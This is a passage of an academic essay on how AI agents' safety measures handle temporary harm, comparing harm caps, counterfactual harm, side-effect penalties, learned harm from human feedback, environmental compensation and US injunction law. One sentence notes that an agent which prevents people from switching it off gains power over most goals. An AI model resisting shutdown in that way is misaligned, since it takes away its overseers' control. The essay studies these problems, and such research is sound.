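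NOAA's worked example makes up for the lost services by improving a nearby site that provides a quarter of the services of healthy marsh. The site starts to improve two years after the spill, reaches the full level ten years later and stays there forever. Each improved acre gains 21.0 discounted acre-years. To offset the 46.1 lost in the 10-acre spill, those responsible would have to improve 46.1 / 21.0 = 2.2 acres, in addition to paying for the restoration of the original marsh. Under a return-probability criterion, the spill would have counted as safe, because the marsh was certain to recover.

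In a hypothetical example from NOAA, a spill halves the services that 20 acres provide. Services stay at that level for two years and then take eight more to recover. The total loss is 60 acre-years, or 55.1 after discounting, and the replacement project needs 2.62 acres to make up for it.

*Habitat and Resource Equivalency Analysis 30 Years* reports that American assessments "nearly always" use this method or its close relative, resource equivalency analysis. The European Union's 2004 Environmental Liability Directive similarly requires "compensatory remediation" for the losses between the damage and full recovery. This remediation must consist of further improvements to nature, not payments to the public.

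The method works in acres because valuing lost services in money is expensive. It assumes that an acre-year is worth the same wherever and whenever the loss or gain occurs. NOAA admits that this assumption can fail, since an additional salmon is worth more after a failed harvest than when salmon are plentiful. The analysis also needs an indicator of how well the habitat is doing. NOAA's example uses the density of grass shrimp, so the marsh counts as recovered when shrimp are as dense as before. That recovery doesn't bring back the shrimp that the oil killed, and the calculation doesn't count anything they may have suffered.

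Compensation does not undo an interim loss. Someone who fished in the marsh and moved away before it recovered gets nothing from a better marsh nearby. NOAA tells trustees to consider who loses and who gains, but the calculation combines losses and gains as if the public were a single owner. This is easier to defend for a marsh than for pain, because relieving one person's pain does not make up for another's.

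### Short and severe, long and mild

A 30 per cent loss of hospital capacity that recovers steadily over 20 days has the same area, 300 percentage-point-days, as a 60 per cent loss that recovers steadily over 10. The two may affect patients quite differently, because a hospital at 70 per cent of capacity might postpone routine operations, while one at 40 per cent might have to turn away emergencies.

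Koenig, Carwehl and Imrie (2025), in *RESMETRIC*, describe the same problem using a deep, short dip in performance and a shallow, long one. Their software therefore also reports the lowest level reached and the time spent below a threshold that the user chooses. The lowest level cannot replace the area, however. *Resilience as a Dynamical Property of Risk Trajectories in CPSoS* (2026), which is about large networks of computer-controlled machines, points out that a peak alone does not show how long a disturbance lasts, and treats the peak, the recovery and the total exposure as separate quantities.

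Koenig and colleagues also offer a score that multiplies several measures together, but they warn that this implicitly weights the measures. A designer who uses such a score has decided how much depth matters relative to duration, perhaps without noticing.

Sometimes the fault lies in the harm function. If losing 60 per cent of a hospital is more than twice as bad as losing 30 per cent, then lost capacity was never a good measure of harm. Suppose the harm grows with the square of the lost share. The two episodes then come to

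$$\int_0^{10} \Big[0.6\Big(1-\frac{t}{10}\Big)\Big]^2 dt = 1.2, \qquad \int_0^{20} \Big[0.3\Big(1-\frac{t}{20}\Big)\Big]^2 dt = 0.6,$$

so the severe one is twice as bad. The sum works well enough once severe states have high enough numbers.

Still, a designer may hold that some states are unacceptable however briefly they last, and that no saving elsewhere can make up for them. This calls for a separate cap on the worst moment:

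$$\max_t\, h(s_t) \le m .$$

With $m = 10$, the cap forbids Pain and permits Outage, even if the limit on total harm is as high as 1,000. Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024), in *Do No Harm*, constrain a robot in this way by replacing the sum in the classical CMDP with the maximum over time, so that the constraint has to hold at every moment. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives an example of a drone that needs both kinds of limit. It must avoid collisions in every state, but the constraint on its battery reserve can apply to the mission as a whole.

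The cap should apply to each person separately. If a hundred people each suffer a mild inconvenience of 1 unit in a single step, the total is 100 units, the same as for one person in agony. If the harm function records only the total, a cap low enough to prevent the agony also forbids the inconvenience. Using a separate harm function for each person solves this, provided the model represents each person individually.

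### Late, repeated and permanent harm

Discounting has a bad effect on limits. With γ = 0.99, 100 units of harm 300 steps from now count as

$$0.99^{300} \times 100 \approx 4.9 .$$

An agent with a limit of 5 therefore could not inflict Pain today but could plan to inflict it 300 steps later. NOAA discounts because people prefer to have resources sooner, which may be true of marshes but gives no reason to think that a later pain hurts less. A designer can avoid this by adding up harm without discounting, as *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* does for costs.

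Without discounting, however, the total grows without bound as harms are repeated. A thousand rounds of Pain and restoration add up to 100,000 units. A limit on each episode does not prevent such repetition. A limit of 60 per episode rules out Pain but still allows the agent to take the service down again each time it comes back up, so users would have it for only one step in 51.

If harm is counted over an agent's whole life, an agent that is useful for long enough will exhaust any fixed limit, unless its work is completely harmless. Suppose a medical robot has a lifetime limit of 60 units and a single outage uses 50 of them. If every vaccination causes a pinprick of 1 unit, the robot would have to stop after ten more patients.

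A limit on harm per period works better. If the agent may cause at most 60 units in any 1,000 consecutive steps, it can cause one outage in that time and can never inflict Pain. The length of the period matters, because a limit on only the long-run average would let an agent inflict Pain once every 10,000 steps, at an average of 0.01 units per step. The cap on the worst moment would still be necessary.

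If restoration never happens, the sum that defines interim harm has no last term. This makes no difference for Scratch, because every term is 0. But a permanent inconvenience of 1 unit per step and permanent agony of 100 units per step both have an infinite total, so the measure can't rank them. The designer needs a horizon, a step at which the counting stops. Over 1,000 steps, the inconvenience totals 1,000 units and the agony 100,000.

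A horizon creates a loophole because harm that continues past it isn't counted. A 50-step outage that starts 5 steps before the horizon contributes only 5 units. A penalty based on the system's state at the horizon, like the one in Bayen and Pfeiffer's version of the crisis-time problem, can account for the other 45.

Discounting also keeps the total finite when losses are permanent, and NOAA uses it for this purpose when a habitat will never fully recover. At 3 per cent, the permanent loss of 10 acres comes to about 343 discounted acre-years, roughly seven times the loss when the marsh recovers over ten years. This comparison seems reasonable for land, but less so in the running example, where with γ = 0.99 a permanent inconvenience of 1 unit per step adds up to 100, the same as a single step of agony.

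Discounting can also change how valuable the replacement appears. In NOAA's example, about 86 per cent of the credit for each acre comes from the years after the new marsh matures. Without discounting, a marsh that lasts forever would receive infinite credit, and a square metre of it would compensate for any spill from which the habitat eventually recovered.

If the harm function counts only suffering, a limit on interim harm permits a painless killing, because every state after the death has a harm of 0. One could assign harm to the state of being dead, but how much depends on the life the person would otherwise have had, so this requires a comparison with another course of events.

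### Compared with what?

Even ordinary interim harm has to be measured against a baseline. If an agent starts work in a hospital where patients are already in pain, counting all their pain as harm done by the agent would include pain caused by their illnesses. Counting only the change since the agent started doesn't solve this, since an untreated illness may get worse by itself. NOAA's baseline for a habitat is the condition it would have been in at each moment if the accident had not happened.

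Engineers' measures often use past performance as the baseline instead, which can make a system with a poor starting point look good. Poulin and Kane mention traffic research in which Los Angeles had longer ordinary delays than Jacksonville but coped better with disruption. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) measures how well people perform when an AI assistant becomes unreliable, dividing each person's later performance by their performance beforehand. A very small starting value makes the result unstable. A one-point drop is a 50% loss for someone who started at 2, but only a 1.25% loss for someone who started at 80.

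Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, give a formal definition for the comparison with what would have happened. They follow the counterfactual comparative account, on which an action harms people if they would have been better off without it. Since "without it" is vague, they compare the action $a$ with a specified default action $\bar a$, such as giving a placebo. If $U_a$ is the person's utility after the action and $U_{\bar a}$ the utility they would have had under the default in the same circumstances, the expected harm is

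$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{0,\; U_{\bar a} - U_a\}\big].$$

Taking the maximum with 0 means that people who gain do not cancel out people who lose.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of those who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the other 40 per cent, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Both treatments have a survival rate of 80 per cent. But half of the patients treatment 2 kills would have survived untreated, so its expected harm is 0.1, while that of treatment 1 is 0.

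| Treatment | Survival rate | Patients saved | Patients harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

In each row, the share saved minus the share harmed is 0.3, the improvement over the untreated survival rate of 0.5. Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the difference in expected utility, so an agent that maximises expected utility is indifferent between the treatments. They suggest subtracting an extra penalty for harm, multiplied by a number that sets the agent's aversion to harm.

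Harm aversion is different from risk aversion. Richens and colleagues describe an AI assistant that manages an uncertain investment for a user. It could make a trade that is certain to increase her return by $10. An agent that only weighs average return against variance never chooses this trade. It either multiplies her stake or, if it is cautious enough, reduces or cancels the investment, because it does not distinguish losses the market would have caused anyway from losses it causes itself.

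Counterfactual harm does not automatically include interim harm. If utility depends only on the final state, Pain followed by full recovery is no worse than waiting, and its counterfactual harm is 0. The utility has to cover the whole course of events. If $s'_t$ is the state that would have occurred under the default, one suitable measure over a period of $H$ steps is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max\Big\{0,\; \sum_{t=1}^{H} h(s_t) - \sum_{t=1}^{H} h(s'_t)\Big\}\Big].$$

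With waiting as the default, this gives 100 for Pain and 50 for Outage.

Comparing totals, like comparing whole lives, allows a later benefit to outweigh an earlier pain. Suppose Parfit's patient would suffer 300 units from his illness without the operation, but suffers only 100 units during the operation. Comparing totals gives the operation a counterfactual harm of 0. Comparing the two paths step by step, and ignoring the steps on which he is better off, would give 100. Comparing totals seems right for a patient who has agreed to the operation. But one person's cure should not cancel another person's pain, so the designer should calculate the counterfactual harm to each person before adding up the results.

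### Counterfactual harm in reinforcement learning

Vaskov and colleagues use the idea to train robots. In ordinary constrained learning, the penalty weight λ keeps rising while the robot violates a constraint. If the robot starts in a state where a violation is unavoidable, such as sliding towards a wall, λ rises forever and disrupts the learning. They therefore count only the violations that the robot could have avoided by switching to a safe default policy, such as braking.

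Vaskov and colleagues compare the robot's policy with the default policy under the same random conditions, because comparing averages could hide harm. A policy could cause accidents on dry roads, where braking would have prevented them, and still match braking on average by doing better on ice. From each state the robot visits, the program works out what would have happened if the default policy had taken over on the same road surface. It counts as harm only the amount by which the robot's own policy does worse, and the constraint requires this harm to be zero. Harm is measured at the worst moment of a run, but they note that the constraint can use a sum instead, which would make it a limit on interim harm relative to the default.

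They tested their constraints in simulations of a rover on a U-shaped track with uncertain friction and a tractor that had to park a trailer. They report that their constraints led to safer policies than existing methods of constrained reinforcement learning. The simulators could replay the same conditions under a different policy. Outside a simulator, a program would have to infer from a causal model what would have happened, and survival rates alone could not distinguish the two treatments in Richens and colleagues' example.

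Repeating the comparison from each new state also prevents offsetting, as Krakovna and colleagues' stepwise baseline does. Because the formula ignores gains, rescuing the vase from the conveyor belt incurs no penalty in the first place.

A good default policy can solve two other problems with using inaction as the baseline. For the car on the winding road, the default can be to brake. After an outage that the agent has caused, the default can be to restart the service at once, as a competent operator would, so that each step of delay counts as harm.

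However, the default must itself be acceptable. Richens and colleagues suggest standard clinical practice as the natural default for judging negligent medical decisions. If a hospital's standard practice had been to operate under curare alone, a surgeon who did the same would have caused no counterfactual harm.

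## Detecting temporary harm without saying what counts as harm

Every measure so far that gave Pain a high penalty needed a harm function, or a utility function that served the same purpose. Reversibility was attractive because it needs neither. A harm function is a kind of list, and a general definition of safety should cover harms that nobody thought to list. Researchers who study side effects, the unnecessary disruptions an agent causes while doing its task, have proposed measures that are more sensitive than the return probability and still need no list. If one of these measures detected temporary harm, a designer could penalize that harm without a harm function.

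### Relative reachability

Plain unreachability depends on whether the agent can get back to one baseline state. The relative reachability of Krakovna and colleagues takes in every state. It is the average loss of reachability in the current state $x$ compared with the baseline state $b$:

$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{y} \max\big(0,\; R(b;y) - R(x;y)\big).$$

The sum is over every state $y$, and $m$ is the number of states. Because of the maximum with 0, states that become easier to reach do not offset states that become harder to reach.

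This penalty grows with the damage, but not in proportion to it. In a room with a hundred vases, each either intact or broken, breaking one vase makes half of all possible arrangements unreachable, so the undiscounted penalty is 0.5. Breaking a second vase adds 0.25, and a third adds 0.125. Breaking all ninety-nine vases after the first adds slightly less in total than breaking the first one did.

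*Learning the Arrow of Time* (Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues, 2019) comes closer to a penalty proportional to the damage. A program uses data from an agent acting at random to learn a function of the state that tends to rise over time. The agent is then penalized for any action that raises the function, and the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is about a hundred times the penalty for breaking one. But fully reversible changes carry no penalty, by design. If every step into pain is followed by a step back out, any rise in the function on the way in is cancelled by the fall on the way out, so the program has no trend to learn.

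Undiscounted relative reachability also gives a penalty of 0 to anything the agent can undo. With discounting, the penalty depends on the delay. If the agent has to spend $n$ steps getting home before it can go anywhere else, the reachability of every other state falls by the fraction $1 - \gamma_r^{\,n}$. This is the same as the discounted unreachability penalty, so it also ranks Pain last.

### The Box experiment

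The main evidence for relative reachability comes from Box, a small grid world in which a box blocks the agent's way to its goal and the agent can move it only by pushing. On the shortest path, the agent pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays forever. On a slightly longer path, the agent pushes it to the right and can later push it back. Reaching the goal earns 50 points and each move loses 1, so an agent with no other penalty takes the shortest path.

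Strictly speaking, both paths are irreversible. After pushing the box back from the right, the agent is on the other side of it and can never restore the exact starting state. The unreachability penalty is therefore at its maximum of 1 on either path, so it gives the agent no reason to take the detour. The relative reachability penalty is higher for pushing the box into the corner, because every state with the box somewhere else becomes unreachable.

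Krakovna and colleagues scored the short path 0 and the detour 1. Agents with the unreachability penalty scored 0 with all three baselines. Agents with relative reachability or attainable utility, a related measure, scored close to 1 with all three.

Box is good evidence that these measures can distinguish a large permanent effect from a small one, but it doesn't test whether they detect temporary harm, because the box harms nobody in either position.

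### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, look at how well the agent could pursue various goals instead of which states it could reach. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_n$. For each one, $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward the agent could expect if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and from then on did its best for that goal. The penalty compares the action with doing nothing, written ∅:

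$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big| Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing) \big| .$$

The agent then maximises its task reward minus a scaled version of this penalty:

$$r(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{z(s)}\,\text{Penalty}(s,a) .$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the actual task, and λ sets how cautious the agent is. The scale $z(s)$ is usually the sum of the values $Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)$, so the units of the auxiliary rewards don't matter.

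The auxiliary goals need not resemble anything the designer wants. Turner and colleagues generated them by giving each state a random value between 0 and 1, and five such goals were enough to prevent side effects in Box. They suggest that the ability to pursue one goal is linked to the ability to pursue many others. For example, spilt paint interferes with every goal that involves a clean floor.

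A service outage is a good case for this method. Suppose one auxiliary goal earns 1 point for every step the service is up. With γ = 0.99, doing nothing is worth 100 points. An outage of 50 steps reduces this to $0.99^{50} \times 100$, or about 60.5, so the method penalizes the agent for a loss of 39.5 points although nobody has told it that outages are bad. People who depend on a service lose options while it is down, and a measure of options can detect this loss.

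Undoing the effect can increase the total penalty, because the penalty uses the absolute value of the change. An agent that has to restart the service itself receives one penalty for the ability it lost and another for the ability it regains. Turner and colleagues counted gains because an agent that stops people from switching it off becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this.

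In one of their tests, called "Damage", a person paces back and forth near the agent's route, and the agent should reach its goal without bumping into them. An ordinary agent walks into the person, while an agent with the penalty avoids them. Contact removes the person from the grid, so the test measures avoidance of a lasting change rather than protection from harm in general. The result might have been different if contact had hurt the person but let them keep walking.

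*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends the method from Q-values to arbitrary scoring functions. It also guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes by adjusting λ while the agent is working. This guarantee is useful, but it requires some way to tell which outcomes are undesirable.

### Preserving the ability to do future tasks

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from a reason why side effects matter: people may want the agent to do something else in the same place later. An agent that has broken a vase cannot put flowers in it tomorrow. They therefore give the agent an extra reward for keeping possible future tasks achievable:

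$$r_{aux}(s) = \beta\, D(s) \sum_i F(i)\; \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\big].$$

$F(i)$ is the probability of future task $i$, and every state is equally likely to be the goal. $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps the agent would need to reach that task's goal state, and β is the importance of future tasks. If returning to the start were the only possible future task, the formula would give the familiar reward for reversibility.

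On its own, this reward would again make the agent take the sushi from the hungry customer. The final version therefore excludes tasks that would have become impossible anyway. It adds a hypothetical second agent that starts from the baseline state, and counts a task as complete only when both agents have reached the goal. In a deterministic environment, this creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

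In Box, agents with no extra reward caused one side effect per episode, and so did agents with a reward for reversibility. Agents with the exact future-task reward caused none. Agents whose future-task reward was estimated by a small neural network, which is more practical in larger environments, still caused 0.22 per episode.

The factor $D(s)$ largely determines how much temporary effects count. It is 1 in the state where the current task ends and $1-\gamma$ in every other state. With $\gamma = 0.99$, each earlier state has a hundredth of the weight of the final one, so damage that the agent repairs before finishing reduces its reward very little.

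Because a stepwise baseline gives the agent no reason to repair its own damage, Krakovna and colleagues recommend the inaction baseline instead. Their example is an agent that must close a door behind it, or the wind will knock over a vase. With discounting, however, the inaction baseline also led the agent to put the rescued vase back on the belt.

The table gives the penalties for the four actions as a share of everything the agent could attain from home. These figures apply when the agent must get home before it can pursue any goal and half of the goals require an unmarked panel. In the last column, the agent's task ends after any restoration, and each figure is the sum of the losses at each step.

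| Action | Interim harm | Relative reachability, undiscounted | Relative reachability or attainable utility, γ = 0.99 | Future tasks, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain | 100 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Outage | 50 | 0 | 0.395 | 0.11 |
| Repair | 0 | 0 | 0.049 | 0.0015 |
| Scratch | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | At least 0.5 |

All three methods penalize the invisible scratch most and the agony least.

### Pain and a flashing lamp

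Choosing a different discount factor or more auxiliary goals will not correct this. Suppose a fifth action makes a lamp flash for one step in an empty room, and then everything returns to how it was. This action has the same transitions as Pain, one step away from home and one step back. Relative reachability and the future-task reward depend only on the transitions, so they give both actions the same penalty. Random auxiliary goals also give both the same penalty on average, because they are as likely to assign high reward to the painful state as low reward. Any penalty large enough to prevent the pain would therefore also prevent the flash.

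The argument applies to every measure that uses only information about which states lead to which. Such a measure can detect a temporary change and how long it lasted, but not whether it hurt. If the measure counts only lost options and ignores delay, it assigns no penalty to brief pain. In *AI Safety*, a short article on relative reachability, Krakovna (2018) acknowledges that people might care about some effects even if these don't reduce future options.

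A designer could measure the victim's options instead of the agent's, since somebody in agony can't work, read or hold a conversation. This would often help, and it would count weeks of severe pain as a serious loss. But it would measure how much the pain limits what the victim can do, not how much it hurts. Dennett's patient under curare is already paralysed and in the middle of an operation, so feeling the scalpel takes away no option that the patient would otherwise have had during those hours.

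Another possible correction, suggested by Krakovna and colleagues, is to multiply each state's term in relative reachability by a weight that reflects how much people value being able to reach that state, and to learn the weights from human feedback. This would help with Scratch, since people could give the unmarked panel almost no weight. Without discounting, it would not help with Pain, because every term in the sum is 0 whatever its weight. The weights would have to apply to being in a state, not to being able to reach it, and weights of that kind are a harm function.

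### Severity and reversibility as separate properties

The designer needs information about which states are bad, and can try to get it from people instead of specifying it in advance. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) gives a taxonomy that lists severity and reversibility as separate properties of a side effect. Severity ranges from mild to safety-critical. A side effect is reversible if the agent or somebody else can undo it. For example, a painter can cover marks that a robot left on a wall.

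One of their examples is a self-driving car that soaks pedestrians because it doesn't slow down for puddles. They consider the problem significant, though not serious enough to take the car off the road. A test of reversibility would miss it because the pedestrians will dry off.

They also classify ten approaches to side effects. By their account, six deal with irreversible effects, four don't distinguish reversible effects from irreversible ones, and none deals specifically with reversible effects.

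*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) shows how a robot might learn the severity of side effects by asking a person about selected situations. The person can approve or disapprove of an action, correct it, pick the safer of two actions, or say how bad an action is. A classifier then labels every action in every state as having no side effect (a penalty of 0), a mild one (5) or a severe one (10). For instance, breaking a vase on a carpet is mild, while breaking one on a hard floor is severe.

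Anand and Saisubramanian run one of their tests in the video game Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a road with ten cars. A car that hits the chicken only knocks it back to its previous position. Under a return-probability criterion, a collision is about as safe as an event can be, but Anand and Saisubramanian label it severe, and the robot can learn to avoid it. A learned penalty can therefore cover reversible harms, which the general measures could not do.

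However, three levels are too few for the running example. If a designer applied these penalties at every step, and people called the pain severe and each step of the outage mild, Pain would get a total penalty of 10 and Outage 250, whereas the harm function gave them 100 and 50. People supplied the labels, but the ranking of the two actions depends on the values 5 and 10, which the designer chose. The method also loses information when people answer briefly, because it records a plain "no" as severe.

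### From comparisons to amounts

People find it easier to compare two courses of events than to put a number on either. Many methods therefore show them pairs of trajectories, which are records of what an agent did and what happened, and ask which is better. The usual way to turn the answers into costs is the Bradley-Terry model. If $C(\tau)$ is the total cost of trajectory τ, it assumes that people prefer $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$ with probability

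$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(C(\tau_2) - C(\tau_1))}} .$$

A program then looks for the costs that best fit the answers.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* points out that learning costs from preferences finds their order more reliably than their size. Suppose everyone prefers waiting to Outage and Outage to Pain. Costs of 0, 10 and 20 predict these preferences almost perfectly, and so do costs of 0, 50 and 100. But a limit of 60 on total harm permits Pain under the first set of costs and forbids it under the second.

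The Bradley-Terry model tends to underestimate average harm, so a system can appear to meet a limit on expected harm when it exceeds it. In many tasks, most runs cause little harm and a few cause a great deal, because one accident leads to others. A robot that has hit an obstacle, for example, is likely to be in trouble for some time. The model tends to produce a symmetrical spread of harm estimates, which underestimates these rare disasters and therefore lowers the average.

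The paper's remedy is to also ask people whether a trajectory was safe. Training then pushes the cost of each unsafe trajectory above a margin δ, not merely above the limit. The paper proves that this gives the learned costs a heavier upper tail, and it reports safer policies than earlier methods produced. But a slight breach and a terrible one get the same "unsafe" label, so the labels alone do not show how far above the margin a cost should be.

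Somebody may also have to suffer a harm before anyone can judge it. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* by producing the bad examples in a simulator, which a program learns from recordings of past behaviour. A person drives a simulated car for a few minutes, including some accidents, then compares pairs of short clips and can add that one is worse because it is unsafe. A preference with a safety reason can count as 1, for example, and an ordinary preference as 0.75, so the answers partly reflect severity. In experiments with real users, these reasons made the car safer in the respects that people had named, but sometimes made its performance or other kinds of safety worse.

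The method needs suitable recordings, a user who understands the task, and a simulator that shows the harm. A learned model of a racing track can show a car running onto the grass, but a model of a hospital ward may not show what a patient feels.

In two other papers, the agent learns about safety from human feedback. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) notes that existing methods need the task and safety to be separated, for example by labelling each separately, and tries instead to learn from ordinary preferences that mix the two. In *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the agent learns about reward and safety only through binary human judgements, and every policy it tries during training must already be safe. The paper proves that this is possible, but the number of judgements in its guarantee grows roughly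 as $1/\varepsilon^8$, where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error multiplies that number by about 256.

### Harm that nobody reports

A learned harm function can include only the harms that the judges notice. Saisubramanian and colleagues warn that feedback may be late or biased. Both faults matter more for temporary harm than for permanent harm. An owner who comes home later can still see a broken vase but may see no sign of a pain that has ended. Anand and Saisubramanian assume that feedback is immediate and accurate. They tested their method only in simulation, with simulated answers or recordings of people playing Freeway.

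The patients under curare show how badly this can fail. An observer comparing videos of two operations would see a motionless patient in both and might prefer the one that used the cheaper drug. Asking the patients afterwards would have worked in the 1940s if anyone had believed them. If they had also been given the amnestic, they would have had no memory of the operation to report, and an agent that learned from patients' complaints would wrongly conclude that the amnestic reduces harm.

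Krakovna and colleagues question how well human oversight can teach an agent to avoid side effects, because this depends on the variety of situations people have judged and on how well the agent generalises from them. They suggest combining oversight with a general penalty, for example by using the penalty as the starting point for a learned reward. This makes sense for permanent damage, where the general penalty covers much of what people failed to mention. For a brief pain of a kind that nobody has judged, however, the agent would start with a penalty close to 0. The robot in Anand and Saisubramanian's method starts by assuming that none of its actions has side effects, so it would keep causing the pain until somebody objected.

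## Money losses that are repaid later

An agent that takes 2,000 dollars from an account and later repays it restores the balance exactly, because dollars are interchangeable. If home is the state in which the account holds 2,000 dollars and repayment is certain, the return probability is 1. The owner may still be worse off if she needed the money while it was missing.

### What a repayment can cover

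Suppose the agent keeps the 2,000 dollars for two years. It could then return only the sum, or add interest at 4 per cent a year, which makes

$$2{,}000 \times 1.04^2 \approx 2{,}163 .$$

It could also make good whatever the absence of the money caused. A victim who had to borrow 2,000 dollars at 20 per cent to pay her rent owes, after two years,

$$2{,}000 \times 1.2^2 = 2{,}880 .$$

If she receives 2,163 dollars, she is 717 short. Other victims do better out of the same payment:

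| Victim | Value of the lost 2,000 after two years | Repaid with interest | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it in savings at 1% | 2,040 | 2,163 | +123 |
| Had it in savings at 4% | 2,163 | 2,163 | 0 |
| Had to borrow at 20% | 2,880 | 2,163 | −717 |

Interest at a standard rate depends only on the sum and the time, so it doesn't reflect the differences between these people. It undercompensates those who pay the most to borrow more than anyone else, and they are usually the people who could least afford the loss.

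Returning the 2,000 dollars restores the victim's bank balance. Any further payment is compensation. Interest compensates for two years without the money but doesn't bring those years back, and a further 717 dollars would cover the cost of the loan. For much the same reason, environmental law separates the losses suffered before a habitat recovers from the cost of restoring it. A victim who couldn't get a loan and went without heating has no loan agreement to show how much she lost, and paying for heating two years later doesn't undo the winter she spent in the cold.

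### When American courts stop a loss in advance

American courts have a rule about money losses that superficially resembles a definition of safety based on the probability of return. Someone who expects to suffer a wrong can ask for a preliminary injunction, an order that stops the other side from acting until the court decides the case. The applicant must normally show that she would otherwise suffer "irreparable" injury, and a loss that money can later repair does not normally qualify.

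The leading case is *Sampson v. Murray*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1974. Jeanne Murray was a probationary employee of a federal agency, which told her on 20 May 1971 that her job would end nine days later. She argued that the agency had broken the rules for dismissing her, and a district court temporarily blocked the dismissal. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that a temporary loss of income, if the employee will ultimately recover it, "does not usually constitute irreparable injury". Under the Back Pay Act, Murray would receive full pay for her time out of work if she won.

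In a footnote, the Court added that a lack of savings or difficulty in finding another job would not be enough to show irreparable harm, "however severely they may affect a particular individual". These are the circumstances that separate the borrower from the saver. The Court left room for an exception in a "genuinely extraordinary situation". Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting in *Sampson v. Murray*, argued that a temporary loss of income could sometimes be irreparable despite the prospect of back pay. But lower courts followed the majority. In *Morgan v. Fletcher*, an appeals court ruled that the loss of 45 per cent of her family's income did not entitle a dismissed employee to a finding of irreparable harm.

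The risk of bankruptcy is one exception. In *Doran v. Salem Inn* (1975), the Supreme Court accepted that this risk could justify a preliminary injunction, because a business that has already failed gains little from winning its case.

Another exception covers constitutional freedoms. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Elrod v. Burns* (1976), employees of a sheriff's office in Illinois complained that they faced dismissal because they did not support the Democratic Party. The trial court had refused an injunction because it saw no irreparable injury. The Supreme Court disagreed, because some employees were under threat and others might already have supported the party to keep their jobs. The leading opinion held that losing First Amendment freedoms "for even minimal periods of time" is an irreparable injury. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit later quoted that passage in a case about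 a group whose meeting attendance had fallen from 47 students to 5.

An employee who must spend three months supporting a party she opposes, and is then free again, has returned to her earlier state. The return probability is 1, but her injury is still irreparable in the legal sense. An injury is legally irreparable when no later remedy, usually money, would be adequate, whether or not the earlier state can return.

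The legal rule comes close to reversing the return-probability criterion's results for Scratch and Pain in the running example. Scratch is permanent, but a court would normally leave the owner to claim damages for any value the panel had lost. Courts accept pain as irreparable, even though Pain in the example is over after one step. In *Harris v. Board of Supervisors* (2004), for instance, an appeals court cited pain from delayed treatment as one reason for stopping Los Angeles County from cutting hospital services.

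### Why the rule is a poor model of safety

The rule determines when a court should step in early, not whether anyone suffered harm. Murray's claim to back pay assumed that a wrongful dismissal would have cost her money, and the Court refused the injunction because she could recover that money later.

Judges also have reasons for restraint that an agent deciding what to do does not. They have to rule before they have heard the whole case, and their order may do harm. In *Sampson*, the Court gave weight to the disruption an order would cause to the civil service's appeals process and to the government's traditional freedom to run its internal affairs, so it demanded a stronger showing from Murray than the usual test might have required. An agent that is unsure whether it may take 2,000 dollars can often wait, with little harm to anybody.

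Leaving a loss to be repaid later also works only if the victim knows what happened and can bring a claim, and whoever caused the loss can pay. A designer who let an agent cause any loss that money could repair, without arranging for the repair, would be copying a legal system without its means of compensating victims.

### Nozick on harm with compensation

If the designer ensures that every victim receives full compensation, it is less clear why the agent should hold back at all. Robert Nozick raised this question about people in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He asked why society should forbid harmful acts instead of allowing them whenever the person responsible pays the victim enough to leave them no worse off than if the act had not happened.

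Nozick's main argument for prohibiting some acts, even if victims would be fully compensated, is that people would fear these acts despite knowing that compensation would follow. Suppose 2,000 dollars would fully compensate a man for a broken arm, and someone tells him that they may break his arm in the next month and will pay him that amount if they do. The man will probably spend the month jumping at noises behind him, and if the attack never comes, he gets nothing for his fear. Where such attacks are lawful, many people who are never attacked will also be afraid. No particular attacker causes this general fear, so there is nobody to charge for it.

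He also objected to how such a system divides the gains. If an agent makes 5,000 dollars with the borrower's money and pays her 2,880, she breaks even and the agent keeps 2,120. If the agent had needed her consent, she could have asked for a share.

The answer from fear seems to get the explanation backwards. People fear having an arm broken because it is bad, and it would be just as bad for somebody who had no idea it was coming. The patients in Dennett's curare case expected a proper anaesthetic, so they had nothing special to fear beforehand. Nozick can reply that a general permission would soon become known and would frighten people. That is probably true, but it makes the wrong done to the first patient depend on whether later patients are afraid.

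Nozick's answer also gives money less protection than limbs. He thought that people do not fear some wrongs if they are sure of full compensation, and he treated these as matters between the victim and the wrongdoer. Someone certain to receive 2,880 dollars in two years, and able to borrow in the meantime, might not fear losing 2,000 dollars now. But few victims can be that certain, and the agent would have to know in advance which of them would need 2,880 dollars and which only 2,040.

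### Goodin on means and ends

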